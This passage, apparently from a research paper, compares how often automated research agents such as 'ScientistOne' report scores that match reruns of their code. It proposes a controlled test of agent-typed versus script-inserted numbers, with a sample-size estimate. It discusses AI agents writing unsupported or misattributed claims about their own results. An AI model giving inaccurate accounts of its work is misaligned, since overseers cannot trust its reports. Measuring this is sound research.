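*ScientistOne* reports a similar comparison. Its developers reran the submitted programs and compared the scores with those in the papers. The scores matched in all 12 of the system's papers that this check covered (95 percent confidence interval, 74 to 100 percent). The lowest match rate among the four other systems was 42 percent. This test also compares whole systems, and it covers only each paper's main score.

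A direct test would give the same agent the same tasks twice, once typing its numbers itself and once having a script insert them from records that include the settings, split, seeds and code version. Annotators would label the numbers by hand without knowing which version they were reading. If 30 percent of the claims in the second round of Alfaqeeh and colleagues' labelling were unsupported, and four in five of those had a wrong source, about 24 percent of the claims were probably misattributed. Detecting a drop from 24 to 12 percent with 80 percent probability would take about 160 independent claims per version, and more in practice because errors within a paper often have a common cause.

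The rule-based checker could not replace the annotators in this test. Structured records have clearer names, so the checker would certify more of the inserted numbers even if the agent made just as many mistakes.
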